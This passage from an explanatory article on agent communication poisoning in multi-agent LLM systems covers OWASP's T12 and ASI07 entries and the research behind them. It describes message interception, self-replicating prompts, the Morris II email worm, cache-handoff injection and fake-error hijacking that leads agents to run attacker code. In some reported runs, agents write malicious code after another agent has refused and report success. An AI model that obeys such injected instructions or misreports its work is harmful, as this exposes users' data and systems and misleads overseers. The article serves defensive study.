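# Agent communication poisoning in multi-agent LLM systems (OWASP threat T12)

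## What is agent communication poisoning, and what does OWASP's T12 entry say?

Agent communication poisoning is the corruption of messages between AI agents so that the group decides or acts wrongly. It is entry T12 in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of seventeen threats to AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security.

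An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools, such as a database or a mail account, to reach a goal. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents, which exchange messages. Often one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and collects the results.

### How agents work together

Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* describes a small health system with three agents. A user asks how their sleep has changed this month and what to do about it. The orchestrator sends the first half of the question to a data agent, which fetches the sleep records and returns them. The orchestrator then passes the records to an advisor agent, receives a recommendation, and merges everything into one answer. The advisor has no direct view of the database and works only from the data agent's report, as relayed by the orchestrator, so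 if somebody changes a figure on the way, the advice changes too.

Real messages between agents carry much more than figures. A January 2026 draft posted with the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, mentions conversational state, task context, intermediate reasoning and shared memory objects.

Two protocols come up often in this literature. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent, as client, to a tool, as server. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for messages between agents. Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, notes in the slide deck *Agentic Security* that such protocols let a company connect to third parties' agents and tools over the internet. A company's agent may therefore exchange messages with agents that belong to someone else.

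### Why a colleague's message can act as a command

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, fetched web pages and other agents' reports as one long sequence of text. Developers label the parts, and AI companies train models to give some parts priority over others. But the labels are part of the same text, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will respect them. Language models have no safeguard as reliable as the one in databases, where a programmer can send the query and the user's input separately so that the database will not execute the input.

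Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that the model obeys although its user did not write it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Sotiropoulos lists output from other agents among the places where attackers hide such text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls inputs with valid syntax but manipulative meaning "semantic attacks". Because their syntax is valid, checking a message's format will not catch them.

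Agents may also trust their peers more than they trust users. *The Three Attack Surfaces in Multi-Agent Communication* (Pan, 2026) cites a test in which 14 of 17 models (82%) would execute malicious commands from a peer agent after refusing the same commands from a user. The figure is second-hand, and it is a share of models rather than of attempts. If it is right, a model's refusal of a user's command is weak evidence that it would refuse the same command from another agent.

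A false number in a report can poison communication between agents without any injected command. Even a model that never obeyed injected instructions would act on the false report if it had no other way to learn the truth.

### The T12 entry

OWASP defines T12 as attackers targeting the channels between agents to "inject false information, misdirect decision-making, and corrupt shared knowledge". The entry then gives five scenarios, each one sentence long and without a setting. They are easier to picture in a company whose agents choose suppliers and place orders.

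1. Collaborative decision manipulation: the attacker feeds misleading information into the agents' exchanges and steers them gradually. Each week's market report rates one supplier slightly too high, until that supplier gets every order.
2. Trust network exploitation: the attacker forges consensus messages and exploits weak authentication. The ordering agent receives notice that three reviewing agents have approved a contract that none of them has seen.
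3. Misinformation injection and cascade poisoning: the attacker plants false data, which spreads slowly or all at once. One agent hears that a supplier is bankrupt and repeats it, and soon five agents are citing one another as confirmation.
4. Communication channel manipulation: the attacker intercepts, alters or delays messages. A warning about low stock arrives word for word as written, an hour after the order deadline.
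5. Consensus mechanism exploitation: the attacker induces disagreement. The pricing agent and the quality agent receive different specifications for the same part and never settle on a bid.

These scenarios do not all describe the same kind of attack, and the entry is much clearer about where the damage appears than about what causes it. The late stock warning contains no false information. For induced disagreement, OWASP describes the attacker as "subtly perturbing decision-making logic", which sounds more like tampering with the agents than with their messages. The scenarios about gradual steering and planted falsehoods leave open whether the attacker broke into the channel, took over an agent or sent an agent a misleading document.

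### Transient data

OWASP contrasts T12 with two older threats from its list for language-model applications, training data poisoning and embedding poisoning. In the first, an attacker plants bad examples before training, which affects the model's weights. In the second, an attacker corrupts the embeddings, the numerical index that lets a model look up documents. In both cases the corrupted material is stored, so a defender can in principle inspect it before the system runs. T12, in OWASP's words, "targets transient and dynamic data". One agent writes a message in the middle of a task and another reads it moments later, so a defender may have nothing to examine unless somebody logged the message.

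This difference is real, but messages do not always stay transient. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of one family of agents, describes contaminated information passing from shared channels into summaries and persistent memory. The IETF draft adds that even where encryption protects each hop, intermediaries and storage layers can truncate, reorder or selectively modify the context without cryptographic checks detecting it. OWASP also makes the same point about transient data for memory poisoning (T1), so the point distinguishes T12 from bad training data but not from T1.

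### The expense-reimbursement example

OWASP's example for T12 is an attack on an automated workflow that reimburses employees' expenses. The workflow extracts the information from each claim, processes the attached documents and routes the claim through the finance system. An attacker exploits misconfigured agent communication to make the AI generate fake reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals.

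The example ends there, without naming the agents that communicate or the messages they send. OWASP introduces the workflow as the job of one agent, although a logging agent and a human-resources agent appear under other threats. *Case Studies*, a third-party digest of a later OWASP guide, also classifies the expense system as a single agent with tools and human review. A single agent has no other agent to deceive, so readers have to reconstruct part of the example for it to illustrate T12.

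A minimal version needs three agents. An approval agent checks claims and sends out a list of the approved ones. A payment agent makes the transfers and reports every withdrawal from the account. A reconciliation agent compares the two lists and writes a report for a human controller. Suppose that one day the approval agent reports 40 claims worth $12,000, and the payment agent reports all 41 withdrawals, worth $21,000, because the attacker took $9,000.

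The misconfiguration could be the one Sotiropoulos describes, an internal message bus that doesn't check who sent a message or whether anyone changed it. The attacker deletes the line for the withdrawal from the payment agent's message and adjusts the total to match. The reconciliation agent now compares 40 items with 40 items and $12,000 with $12,000, and it reports no discrepancy. Alternatively, the attacker leaves that line in place and adds a forty-first claim, for $9,000, to the approval agent's list, which also makes the books balance.

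The reconciliation agent went wrong because its only information about the bank account came from another agent. It didn't follow a hidden instruction or make an arithmetic mistake. If it had been able to read the bank statement itself, it would have caught the deleted line, but not the forged claim.

### Neighbouring threats

Six other entries in the catalogue sit close to T12.

| Entry | What the attacker exploits | An example from OWASP | Difference from T12 |
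|---|---|---|---|
| T1, memory poisoning | What an agent has stored | A travel agent "learns" that charter flights are free | The falsehood sits in memory and comes back in later tasks |
| T5, cascading hallucination | A model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods | A false treatment guideline grows through successive medical answers | The model supplies part of the error, and one agent is enough |
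| T9, identity spoofing | Weak authentication | A stolen access token lets an attacker act as a company's agent | The lie is about who is acting |
| T13, rogue agents | A malicious or compromised agent inside the system | A compromised HR agent grants fraudulent pay rises | A participant has gone bad, and the channel may be sound |
| T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems | Delegation and trust between agents | A request circulates until an agent grants access, assuming an earlier check | A person games the workflow, possibly without altering a message |
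| T16, protocol abuse | Flaws in MCP, A2A or their implementations | A malicious agent abuses a consent step and approves a data deletion | The defect lies in the protocol or the code that implements it |

The threats in OWASP's catalogue overlap more than the table suggests. One of OWASP's examples of identity spoofing is a malicious agent that mimics a home-security assistant and issues false "all clear" signals, which are also false messages between agents. Forged consensus is listed under T12 but depends on weak authentication.

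Suppose a mail agent reads an email with hidden instructions, then tells a payment agent that a supplier has a new bank account, already verified. The payment agent sends the money. The hidden text fits OWASP's entry on goal manipulation (T6), the mail agent now counts as compromised (T13), and its report is false information passed between agents (T12). If the payment agent saves the account number for next time, memory poisoning applies too. Nobody tampered with the channel between the agents, since the report came from the genuine mail agent and arrived exactly as sent.

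*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes this sort of indirect route as a deliberate strategy, in which an attacker takes over a weakly protected agent, such as one that reports the weather, and uses it to reach a better-protected one.

Researchers label such cases in different ways. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, uses the codes from OWASP's later top-ten list and assigns them by where the corruption occurs. A case counts as insecure inter-agent communication when someone injects, spoofs, replays, intercepts or alters a message in transit. The registry codes corruption of stored context as memory poisoning, and an agent that acts harmfully outside its intended function as a rogue agent. One incident can have several codes. Under these rules, the email case is clearly a hijacked goal, but it counts as a communication failure only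 if "injected" is read broadly.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) classifies attacks by cause instead. In its threat model, indirect prompt injection and memory or context poisoning can cause the part of insecure inter-agent communication that does not involve protocols. The investigator then looks for the call that first brought the malicious data into the application. In the email case, the search leads back to the inbox, and the report to the payment agent is an intermediate step.

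Tracing the entry point is probably more useful for somebody repairing the system. The registry's rule is better for deciding whether a check on the message itself would have helped. Here a digital signature would have correctly shown that the mail agent wrote the report.

T12 also applies only when there is an attacker, but messages between agents can cause problems without one. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) lists two such problems that OWASP's guide did not cover. An agent may mix up what several others, with different roles, have written on a shared message board. A security filter that paraphrases messages to prevent covert coordination may also remove context that the recipient needed. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had influenced one another on an unsanctioned message board the month before. No outsider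 had tampered with the messages, so the incident falls outside T12 as OWASP words it.

### From T12 to ASI07

The first version of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) dates from February 17, 2025, and its threat catalogue ended at T15. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) followed on April 23 and applied the catalogue to multi-agent systems. Version 1.1 of the catalogue, released in December 2025, added protocol abuse as T16 and supply-chain compromise as T17. The later addition of T16 probably explains some of its overlap with T12, which still includes a scenario about vulnerabilities in communication protocols.

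In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call version 1.1 a minor update, synchronised with a new, shorter list. OWASP (2025) published that list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, on December 9. Its seventh item, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication".

Along with the new name, ASI07 shifts the focus from the attacker's actions, as in T12, to the missing protections. In Sotiropoulos's summary, a lack of encryption, authentication or semantic validation between agents lets attackers tamper with messages, replay old ones or manipulate goals. (Semantic validation means checking what a message asks for, as well as who sent it.) In his example, an attacker registers a fake peer by cloning a real agent's descriptor, the file that lists what the agent can do for other agents to see. Other agents accept the fake and send it coordination messages,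 so the attacker can intercept or modify privileged instructions.

Velida's account of ASI07 also includes eavesdroppers who cannot read any message but may still infer from timing and behaviour how the agents reach decisions. T12 includes nothing comparable. Velida distinguishes ASI07, which concerns messages in real time, from the Top 10's entry on memory and context poisoning, which concerns stored knowledge. This distinction is clearer than the one between T12 and T1 in the older catalogue, because T1 also covers short-term memory.

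Sotiropoulos lists the older catalogue among the standards the Top 10 maps to. Judging by their wording, the entries in the two lists do not correspond one to one. ASI07 covers most of T12, much of T16, and the part of T9 about fake peers. The spread of misinformation in T12 more closely matches ASI08, "Cascading Failures", where a single fault propagates from agent to agent.

In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the ten risks as "not theoretical" and cite a named incident or exploit for six of them, but not for ASI07.

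## How does tampering with one message or one agent change what the group decides?

Most evidence about these attacks comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers give a small team of agents quiz questions or programming problems, corrupt one message or one agent, and count how often the team gets a wrong answer. In some experiments the attack spoils almost no answers, and in others it spoils nearly all of them. Much of that difference seems to depend on whether the other agents have another way to find out what the corrupted message got wrong.

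### Intercepting one agent's messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can read and change only the messages that reach one agent, the victim. The attacker knows the group's task but not its communication topology (who can send messages to whom) or which models the agents use.

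A separate language model does the attacker's writing, in a loop:

1. It receives the messages meant for the victim.
2. It compares them with its own previous instruction and judges how far that instruction moved the group towards the attacker's goal.
3. It writes a new instruction that fits the victim's role, and sends it to the victim.
4. The victim replies to its colleagues as usual, and their reactions appear in the next batch of intercepted messages.

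The other agents only ever hear from a genuine colleague.

He et al. built teams with the AutoGen and Camel toolkits and ran every agent on GPT-4o, including the adversarial one. Some attacks aimed to produce a specific wrong output. On multiple-choice questions, the goal was to make the team shift its answer by four letters, and on programming problems, it was to make the team add a function that scans the names of the user's files. Other attacks aimed to make the team refuse the task. The table gives attack success rates on AutoGen, in per cent.

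| Topology | Shifted answer (biology quiz) | Extra function (programming) | Refusal (biology quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 3 agents | 93.1 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Tree of 6 agents | 40.7 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Complete graph of 3 agents | 43.9 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Random links, 4 agents | 51.5 | 82.6 | 89.2 |

Camel's rates ranged from 49% to 99%, although the figures for the tree and the complete graph are swapped between the paper's tables.

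On the quiz, the chain did far worse than the rest, largely because only the first agent receives the question and the attacker sits between the first agent and the second. The last two agents know only what the attacker lets through. In a complete graph, where every agent can message every other, honest agents can object to a strange answer. But when the attacker intercepted messages to the third speaker instead of the second, the attack's success rate rose from 44% to 95%, probably because fewer objections could follow before a judge model read the discussion and chose an answer.

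The attack that inserted an extra function succeeded in almost every setup. He et al. suggest that the function met little resistance because the program still solved the problem. Persuasion also mattered. When the adversarial model was less authoritative and insistent, the attack's success rate on quiz questions in the tree-structured group fell from 41% to 20%.

He and colleagues then attacked two existing systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT passes work down a chain with no step for correction, and it added the function in 76% to 100% of tasks, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack's success rate was 0% when the victim was the chief executive or the product officer, and 45% to 69% when it was the technology officer or the programmer. He and colleagues think the chief executive and product officer had little room to pass on the attack because ChatDev prescribes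 a goal and an output for each phase. This is some evidence that narrow message formats help, at least for agents that don't write the code.

### When one member keeps making mistakes

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a team's work suffers when one member is unreliable. It introduces errors in two ways. AutoTransform identifies the task in an agent's role description, lists subtle ways to do it badly, and rewrites the description accordingly. AutoInject edits the agent's messages without changing the agent. The experimenter can set the share of messages to corrupt and the share of lines to corrupt in each, but by default AutoInject corrupts a fifth of the lines in every message. AutoInject is closer to T12, because AutoTransform creates what OWASP would call a rogue agent.

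The experiments used six published systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Two were linear, with work passing one way. Two were flat, with all members talking to one another. The other two were hierarchical, combining one-way reporting with discussion. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging which of two texts is better, all scored from 0 to 100. Linear teams lost 23.7 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and hierarchical teams 5.5. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 under the two methods, but still ranks them as the most resilient.)

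The hierarchical teams' advantage probably comes more from redundancy than from hierarchy. In one of them, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge always has an answer from an uncorrupted debater. In one of the linear teams, a single agent writes all the code and the others analyse the task or test the result. The systems also differ in prompts and number of agents, and two systems per structure is a small sample.

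Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation, where one bad sentence does limited harm. Some errors helped, because an obvious mistake could make the other agents recheck the code and fix an older bug as well. But the other agents accepted faulty code when someone added a comment that the bug was fixed.

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o did not make the teams safer overall. The loss from AutoInject barely changed, from 12.1 points to 11.3, but the loss from AutoTransform rose from 11.4 to 18.2. GPT-4o followed instructions better, including the instruction to make subtle mistakes.

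Huang and colleagues also tested two defenses. The "Challenger" adds a line to every agent's role telling it to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects them. One programming team with a linear structure normally solved 76.2% of its problems. AutoTransform cut this to 43.3%, and the two defenses together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Under AutoInject, the team solved 40.9% without the defenses and 73.8% with both.

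These recoveries are impressive, but neither AutoTransform nor AutoInject adapts its errors to what the checkers catch, as the adversarial model in Agent-in-the-Middle might. The Inspector can also rewrite every message in the system, so anyone who took it over would have more power than that attacker had.

### Do more links help?

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) tested the effect of topology more directly. Six agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, first answered a question alone. Then, in each of ten rounds, they read their neighbours' answers and reasoning and revised their own. One agent had instructions to argue for wrong answers. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the five honest agents before the discussion and after the tenth round.

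| Topology | True-or-false facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Cycle | 93.9 → 78.2 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete graph | 94.1 → 80.4 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

The star network lost 28 points on facts, by far the largest drop. Yu and colleagues conclude that sparser networks are safer, but their results fit this only loosely. The complete graph has the most links, yet it beat the cycle and the tree on facts and every other topology on maths.

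An extra link gives a falsehood another route, but it also gives an honest agent another source to compare it with. In the complete graph, every honest agent hears directly from the attacker and from four other honest agents. Whether this helps depends on how well the agents can judge who is right. They could rework a maths problem, and the complete graph's accuracy on maths rose to 89.6% in the first two rounds before it slipped, but they couldn't look up a fact. Honest agents can even correct the attacker. In a version of the experiment about recognising biased statements, the attacker's own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph, but never passed 10.9% in the tree.

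The attacker's position may explain the differences between networks as much as the number of links does. The paper reports the share of shortest routes between agents on which the attacker could interfere: 17% in the chain and the complete graph, 50% in the star and 57% in the tree. Those figures fit an attacker at the end of the chain but at the centre of the star. If so, the attacker had a weak position in the chain and the strongest possible position in the star.

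NetSafe, by Yu and colleagues, found the chain safest on facts, while the resilience study by Huang and colleagues found linear teams the most fragile, as He and colleagues did for the chain. The findings differ partly because the studies scored different things. NetSafe averages over all honest agents, and a falsehood takes several rounds to travel down a chain, so the agents at the far end keep the average up. The other two studies score the finished product, which has to pass through the corrupted agent or the victim. A chain can therefore keep most of its agents well informed and still deliver the wrong answer. For a company that acts on the final output, the score of the finished product usually matters more.

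Later work has not settled the question:

- Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, replaced selected agents' responses with fixed, biased ones on models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks included predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. Chains and cycles changed their decisions most, and densely linked networks changed least. In a star, corrupting the central agent did more than corrupting an outer one.
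- *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found the reverse for cycles: false claims spread least there, and most in networks with a few highly connected hubs.
- *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found no single pattern. The star was riskiest for Qwen3-VL and a fully meshed network for Llama 70B, while GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every topology.

In *Corrupting Ties*, every agent received the same case data at the start, so the results show that a chain can be fragile even when its members do not depend on one another for the facts. The paper's averages leave out agents that the false response could not reach, which removes the advantage that chains had in NetSafe. However, it counts changed decisions, and some of the changes may have been improvements.

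The GPT-5.4 result is the most encouraging for stronger models, but it measures how often a team carries out a harmful request. A model can be very good at refusing harmful requests and still accept a false delivery date as true. None of these three studies reruns Agent-in-the-Middle or AutoInject on a 2026 frontier model.

A false belief may also do less harm than its spread suggests. In *Colosseum* (2026), several adversarial agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week. Belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the harm to the group's schedule could be much smaller.

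### Falsehoods that outlast the conversation

Agent-in-the-Middle and AutoInject both need somebody to keep tampering with messages. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead put the falsehood inside an agent's model. Their attacker supplies one agent to a shared platform but cannot simply tell it to lie, because the platform writes all the prompts.

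The attacker first trains the agent to be persuasive. The model answers each question both briefly and at length with supporting evidence, and the attacker trains it to give the longer kind of answer. Next, the attacker edits one layer of the model so that it outputs a false fact, for example that a baseball player plays football. The agent then argues for the false fact as it would for a true one, and invents evidence for it. The training and editing moved its score on a general knowledge test by less than half a point, so a routine capability check would not reveal them.

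Ju and colleagues put five agents in a group chat for three rounds, using the small open models Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The honest agents ended up giving the false answer 38% to 51% of the time on one set of facts and 22% to 43% on another, depending on the model. Persuasion training nearly doubled the rate for Vicuna on the first set, from 23% to 42%, but hardly changed it for Llama 3.

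Some honest agents then saved the chat in a searchable store and consulted it when they answered later questions. The attacker's agent was gone by then, but the saved passages still contained its false claim and invented evidence, along with any honest agents' messages repeating the claim. On the first set of facts, agents that consulted the store gave the false answer 27% to 51% of the time. At this point T12 has become memory poisoning. The agents had no search tool or other outside source in this experiment, and might have done better with one.

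*PsySafe* (2024) also corrupts the agent rather than the channel, by giving agents dark personality traits to make them behave dangerously. According to the paper, it is not yet known how the traits produce this effect, and an agent can behave dangerously even after a safe score on a psychological test.

In NetSafe, Yu and colleagues used the same technique on GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn five of six agents malicious. The remaining agent barely changed. Its messages had a toxicity score of 0.097, while the attackers averaged 0.920. In the same study, a single agent spreading plausible falsehoods did much more damage than the five openly malicious agents, because models learn in training to refuse toxic content, but a well-argued falsehood doesn't look dangerous.

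### When agents do not exchange text

In all the experiments so far, a person could read the messages. Some newer systems save computing time by having agents exchange messages that people can't read. When a language model reads a text, it computes a large set of numbers, called the key-value cache, which it uses to write its reply. One agent can pass its cache to another, so the second agent doesn't need to read the text again. If the agents use different models, a learned component called a mapper translates the cache.

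Attackers can tamper with these handoffs too. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), the attack adds specially trained numbers to the cache as it passes between agents. *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes a watermark to reveal such changes, cites an earlier attack that cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points when it altered both the keys and the values in the cache. *KVMARK* also describes a system that sends a short text alongside the cache. An attacker can corrupt that cache and leave the text intact, so anyone reading the text would notice nothing.

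*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a handoff can be dangerous even when nobody tampers with it. The attacker only plants an instruction in outside content, such as a web page. A small subagent, Llama 3.2 3B, reads the content and passes its cache to the main agent, Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data.

The main agent obeyed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the content itself. The rate rose to 26–30% when it received the subagent's cache with the four default mappers, and to 44.2% with the worst mapper. The rate was only 1.9% with one mapper, but mainly because the main agent often refused the whole request.

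In a control experiment, an ordinary Llama model of the same size read the content and passed its cache to the main agent without a mapper. The main agent still obeyed 31.9% of the instructions. The protection was lost because the special training had mostly changed how the main agent reads untrusted text, and in a handoff another model does the reading.

Baser and colleagues then built HandoffGuard, a small component that corrects the cache on arrival. With one of the default mappers, its milder version cut the success rate from 29.6% to 10.0%. The stricter version cut it to zero, but it did so by refusing 94% of the inputs that contained an injection and 18% of the clean ones. A defender could still scan a web page before the subagent reads it, but a log of the handoff would contain only numbers.

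## How can a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent?

A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that makes a model copy the instruction into its output, where other agents read it. Unlike Agent-in-the-Middle, it doesn't require continual tampering. The attacker only has to reach one agent, for example with a web page or an email, and the agents' ordinary messages can then spread the instruction.

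### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built a self-replicating prompt from four parts:

- Hijacking makes an agent abandon its original task.
- The payload gives each agent a job that suits its role and tools.
- The data field is a shared note, to which agents add whatever they collect.
- Self-replication makes the agent repeat the whole text for the next agent.

In the data-theft version, a web-reading agent opens a poisoned page and outputs the infecting text. A database agent reads that output, adds internal records and passes everything on. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the records to the attacker's server. Only the web-reading agent opened the page. In other versions, the last agent shows the user a malicious link but leaves out the copying instruction, so the user sees no trace of the infection.

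Lee and Tiwari tested these attacks on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents shared the full message history, an agent could be infected even if the one before it had failed to repeat the text. When each agent saw only part of the history, the spread stopped if one agent failed to repeat the text, and success rates were about 20% lower.

Another injection in the tests passed on a command without copying itself. With partial histories, it often failed to get past the second agent. With shared histories, it did much better, and in data theft involving more than three agents it outperformed the self-replicating version by about 8%, probably because each agent had less to do.

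*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports a success rate of over 80% for Prompt Infection with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was harder to infect, largely because it was worse at carrying out the malicious instructions. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored them in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often did nothing, made an error or copied the text incompletely.

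As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM tagging, which puts an agent's name in front of its output to show the next agent that the text didn't come from the user. Tagging alone cut the attack's success rate by only 5%, as a model can still obey a malicious instruction that is labelled as another agent's output.

Tagging worked much better in combination:

- With marking, which inserts a special symbol into text to separate agents' words from the user's, no attacks succeeded.
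- With an added instruction never to modify the user's request, 3% succeeded.
- With the "sandwich" defence, which wraps agents' messages in the user's instructions, 16% succeeded.

The result for marking may not hold against other attacks. Marking alone also blocked every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari wrote a version of the attack that neutralised the marking symbol. They wrote all their attacks by hand, and they note that automatically generated ones can bypass such defences.

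### Morris II and its detector

A chain of agents usually finishes its task and stops, so an instruction must be stored somewhere to reach later conversations. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used the storage that email assistants already have. Many assistants keep past emails in a searchable database and add the most relevant ones to the model's input before writing a new email. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

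The attack, which Cohen and colleagues named Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, works like this:

1. The attacker sends an email containing a self-replicating prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores it automatically.
2. Later, the recipient asks the assistant to write to somebody else, and the database search returns the poisoned email.
3. The model copies the prompt into the new email, along with private details from other retrieved emails.
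4. The next recipient's assistant stores that email, and the cycle starts again.

Nobody has to click a link or open an attachment, but the assistant still has to index, retrieve and process the email, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on an assistant they had built, using real emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The attack compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model generated.

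The Virtual Donkey detector looks for text the model has copied from its input into its output. In tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. But a worm that rewords itself could escape detection, and harmless emails often quote earlier ones, which could cause false alarms.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested both problems on DonkeyRail, a later public detector from the same line of research. Xiao passed a harmless instruction through three email agents. Each agent had to add seven to a new ticket number and pass the procedure on, so it could not succeed by copying an old answer. Xiao wrote the instruction in 72 ways, including paraphrases and encoded text.

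With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of the 72 versions produced a first email whose instruction both later agents carried out. DonkeyRail missed 8 of those 19 emails. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, and in 68 of those 70 the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 15 but caught only one of the 19 emails. Copied text is therefore a poor sign of infection, at least for assistants that quote a lot.

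GPT-6.1 Sol didn't carry out the instruction in any of its 72 chains. Xiao let Sol reason briefly before answering but didn't let Luna reason at all, so training may not explain the whole difference between the models.

### How fast an infection spreads

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. In each round, they randomly paired the agents, with one questioner and one answerer in each pair. The questioner picked an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer saved the image.

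Gu and colleagues altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it whatever the topic, and would ask and answer harmful questions when they saw it. They put the image in the album of one agent out of a million. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were infected.

Their model of the spread has three quantities. The share of agents carrying the image in round t is c(t), β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. An agent recovers when newer images push the bad one out of its album. Then:

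c(t+1) = (1 − γ)c(t) + βc(t)(1 − c(t))/2

The first term counts the infected agents that don't recover. In the second, c(t)(1 − c(t)) is the chance that a pair has an infected questioner and a clean answerer. The formula divides by two because there are half as many pairs as agents.

Subtracting c(t) from both sides gives the change in one round:

c(t+1) − c(t) = c(t) × [β/2 − γ − βc(t)/2]

If β is above zero but no more than 2γ, then β/2 − γ is zero or negative, and the last term lowers the bracket further. The infected share therefore falls in every round. It can settle only where the change is zero, which here happens only at c = 0, so the infection dies out.

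If β is greater than 2γ, the change is also zero at c = 1 − 2γ/β, and the infected share settles there. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. At that level, new infections add 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 2 = 7.5% of all agents each round, and recoveries remove 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. To end this outbreak, a defender would have to raise the recovery rate to 0.4 or cut the infection rate to 0.2.

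A defence therefore doesn't have to block every transmission, as long as agents also recover quickly. Lee and Tiwari saw something similar in a simulated town where agents chatted in random pairs and chose which memories to recall partly by importance scores from a model. When the infecting text also manipulated its score, it reached all 10 agents in under five turns, and all 20 in a larger town in just over six. Without the manipulation, the text scored low, agents stopped recalling it, and the infection vanished after three turns.

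A million identical agents are close to a worst case, because an image that works on one is likely to work on the rest. β would probably be lower in a population running different models.

### Control-flow hijacking

An instruction can also travel between agents without copying itself. Triedman and colleagues studied systems in which an orchestrator reads the other agents' reports and decides what to do next. Their attack imitates an error message, so that it looks like part of such a report:

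1. The user asks the system to open a file or web page, which the attacker has written.
2. The agent that opens it finds what looks like an access error, along with a claim that the system must run a certain file to see the contents.
3. The agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator treats running the file as the next step and assigns it to the agent that executes code.
5. The code gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

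The table shows how often a malicious web page got systems to run the attacker's code, in per cent.

| Framework | Average | Range across models | Ordinary indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 67 | 33–88 | 0 |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 70 | 38–98 | Not reported |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 77 | 60–100 | 1 |
| Crew AI | 53 | 43–62 | 0 |
| MetaGPT | 45 | 2–90 | 0 |

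The AutoGen averages here come from the paper's results for each model. The paper prints averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, but these match its results for a malicious local file, so the two sets of averages are probably swapped.

GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it directly, yet the web page succeeded against GPT-4o systems 58% to 90% of the time because no agent received an openly malicious request from a stranger. The agent that read the page reported an error, as it should, and the orchestrator did its job by looking for a way around the error. The agent that executed the code was acting on a request from its own orchestrator.

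Triedman and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. The attack also worked when AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order, so it does not depend on an orchestrator choosing the next agent.

One agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one run, a coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a warning not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent included a note in the code saying the code was dangerous, but reported success to the orchestrator.

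### A common benchmark

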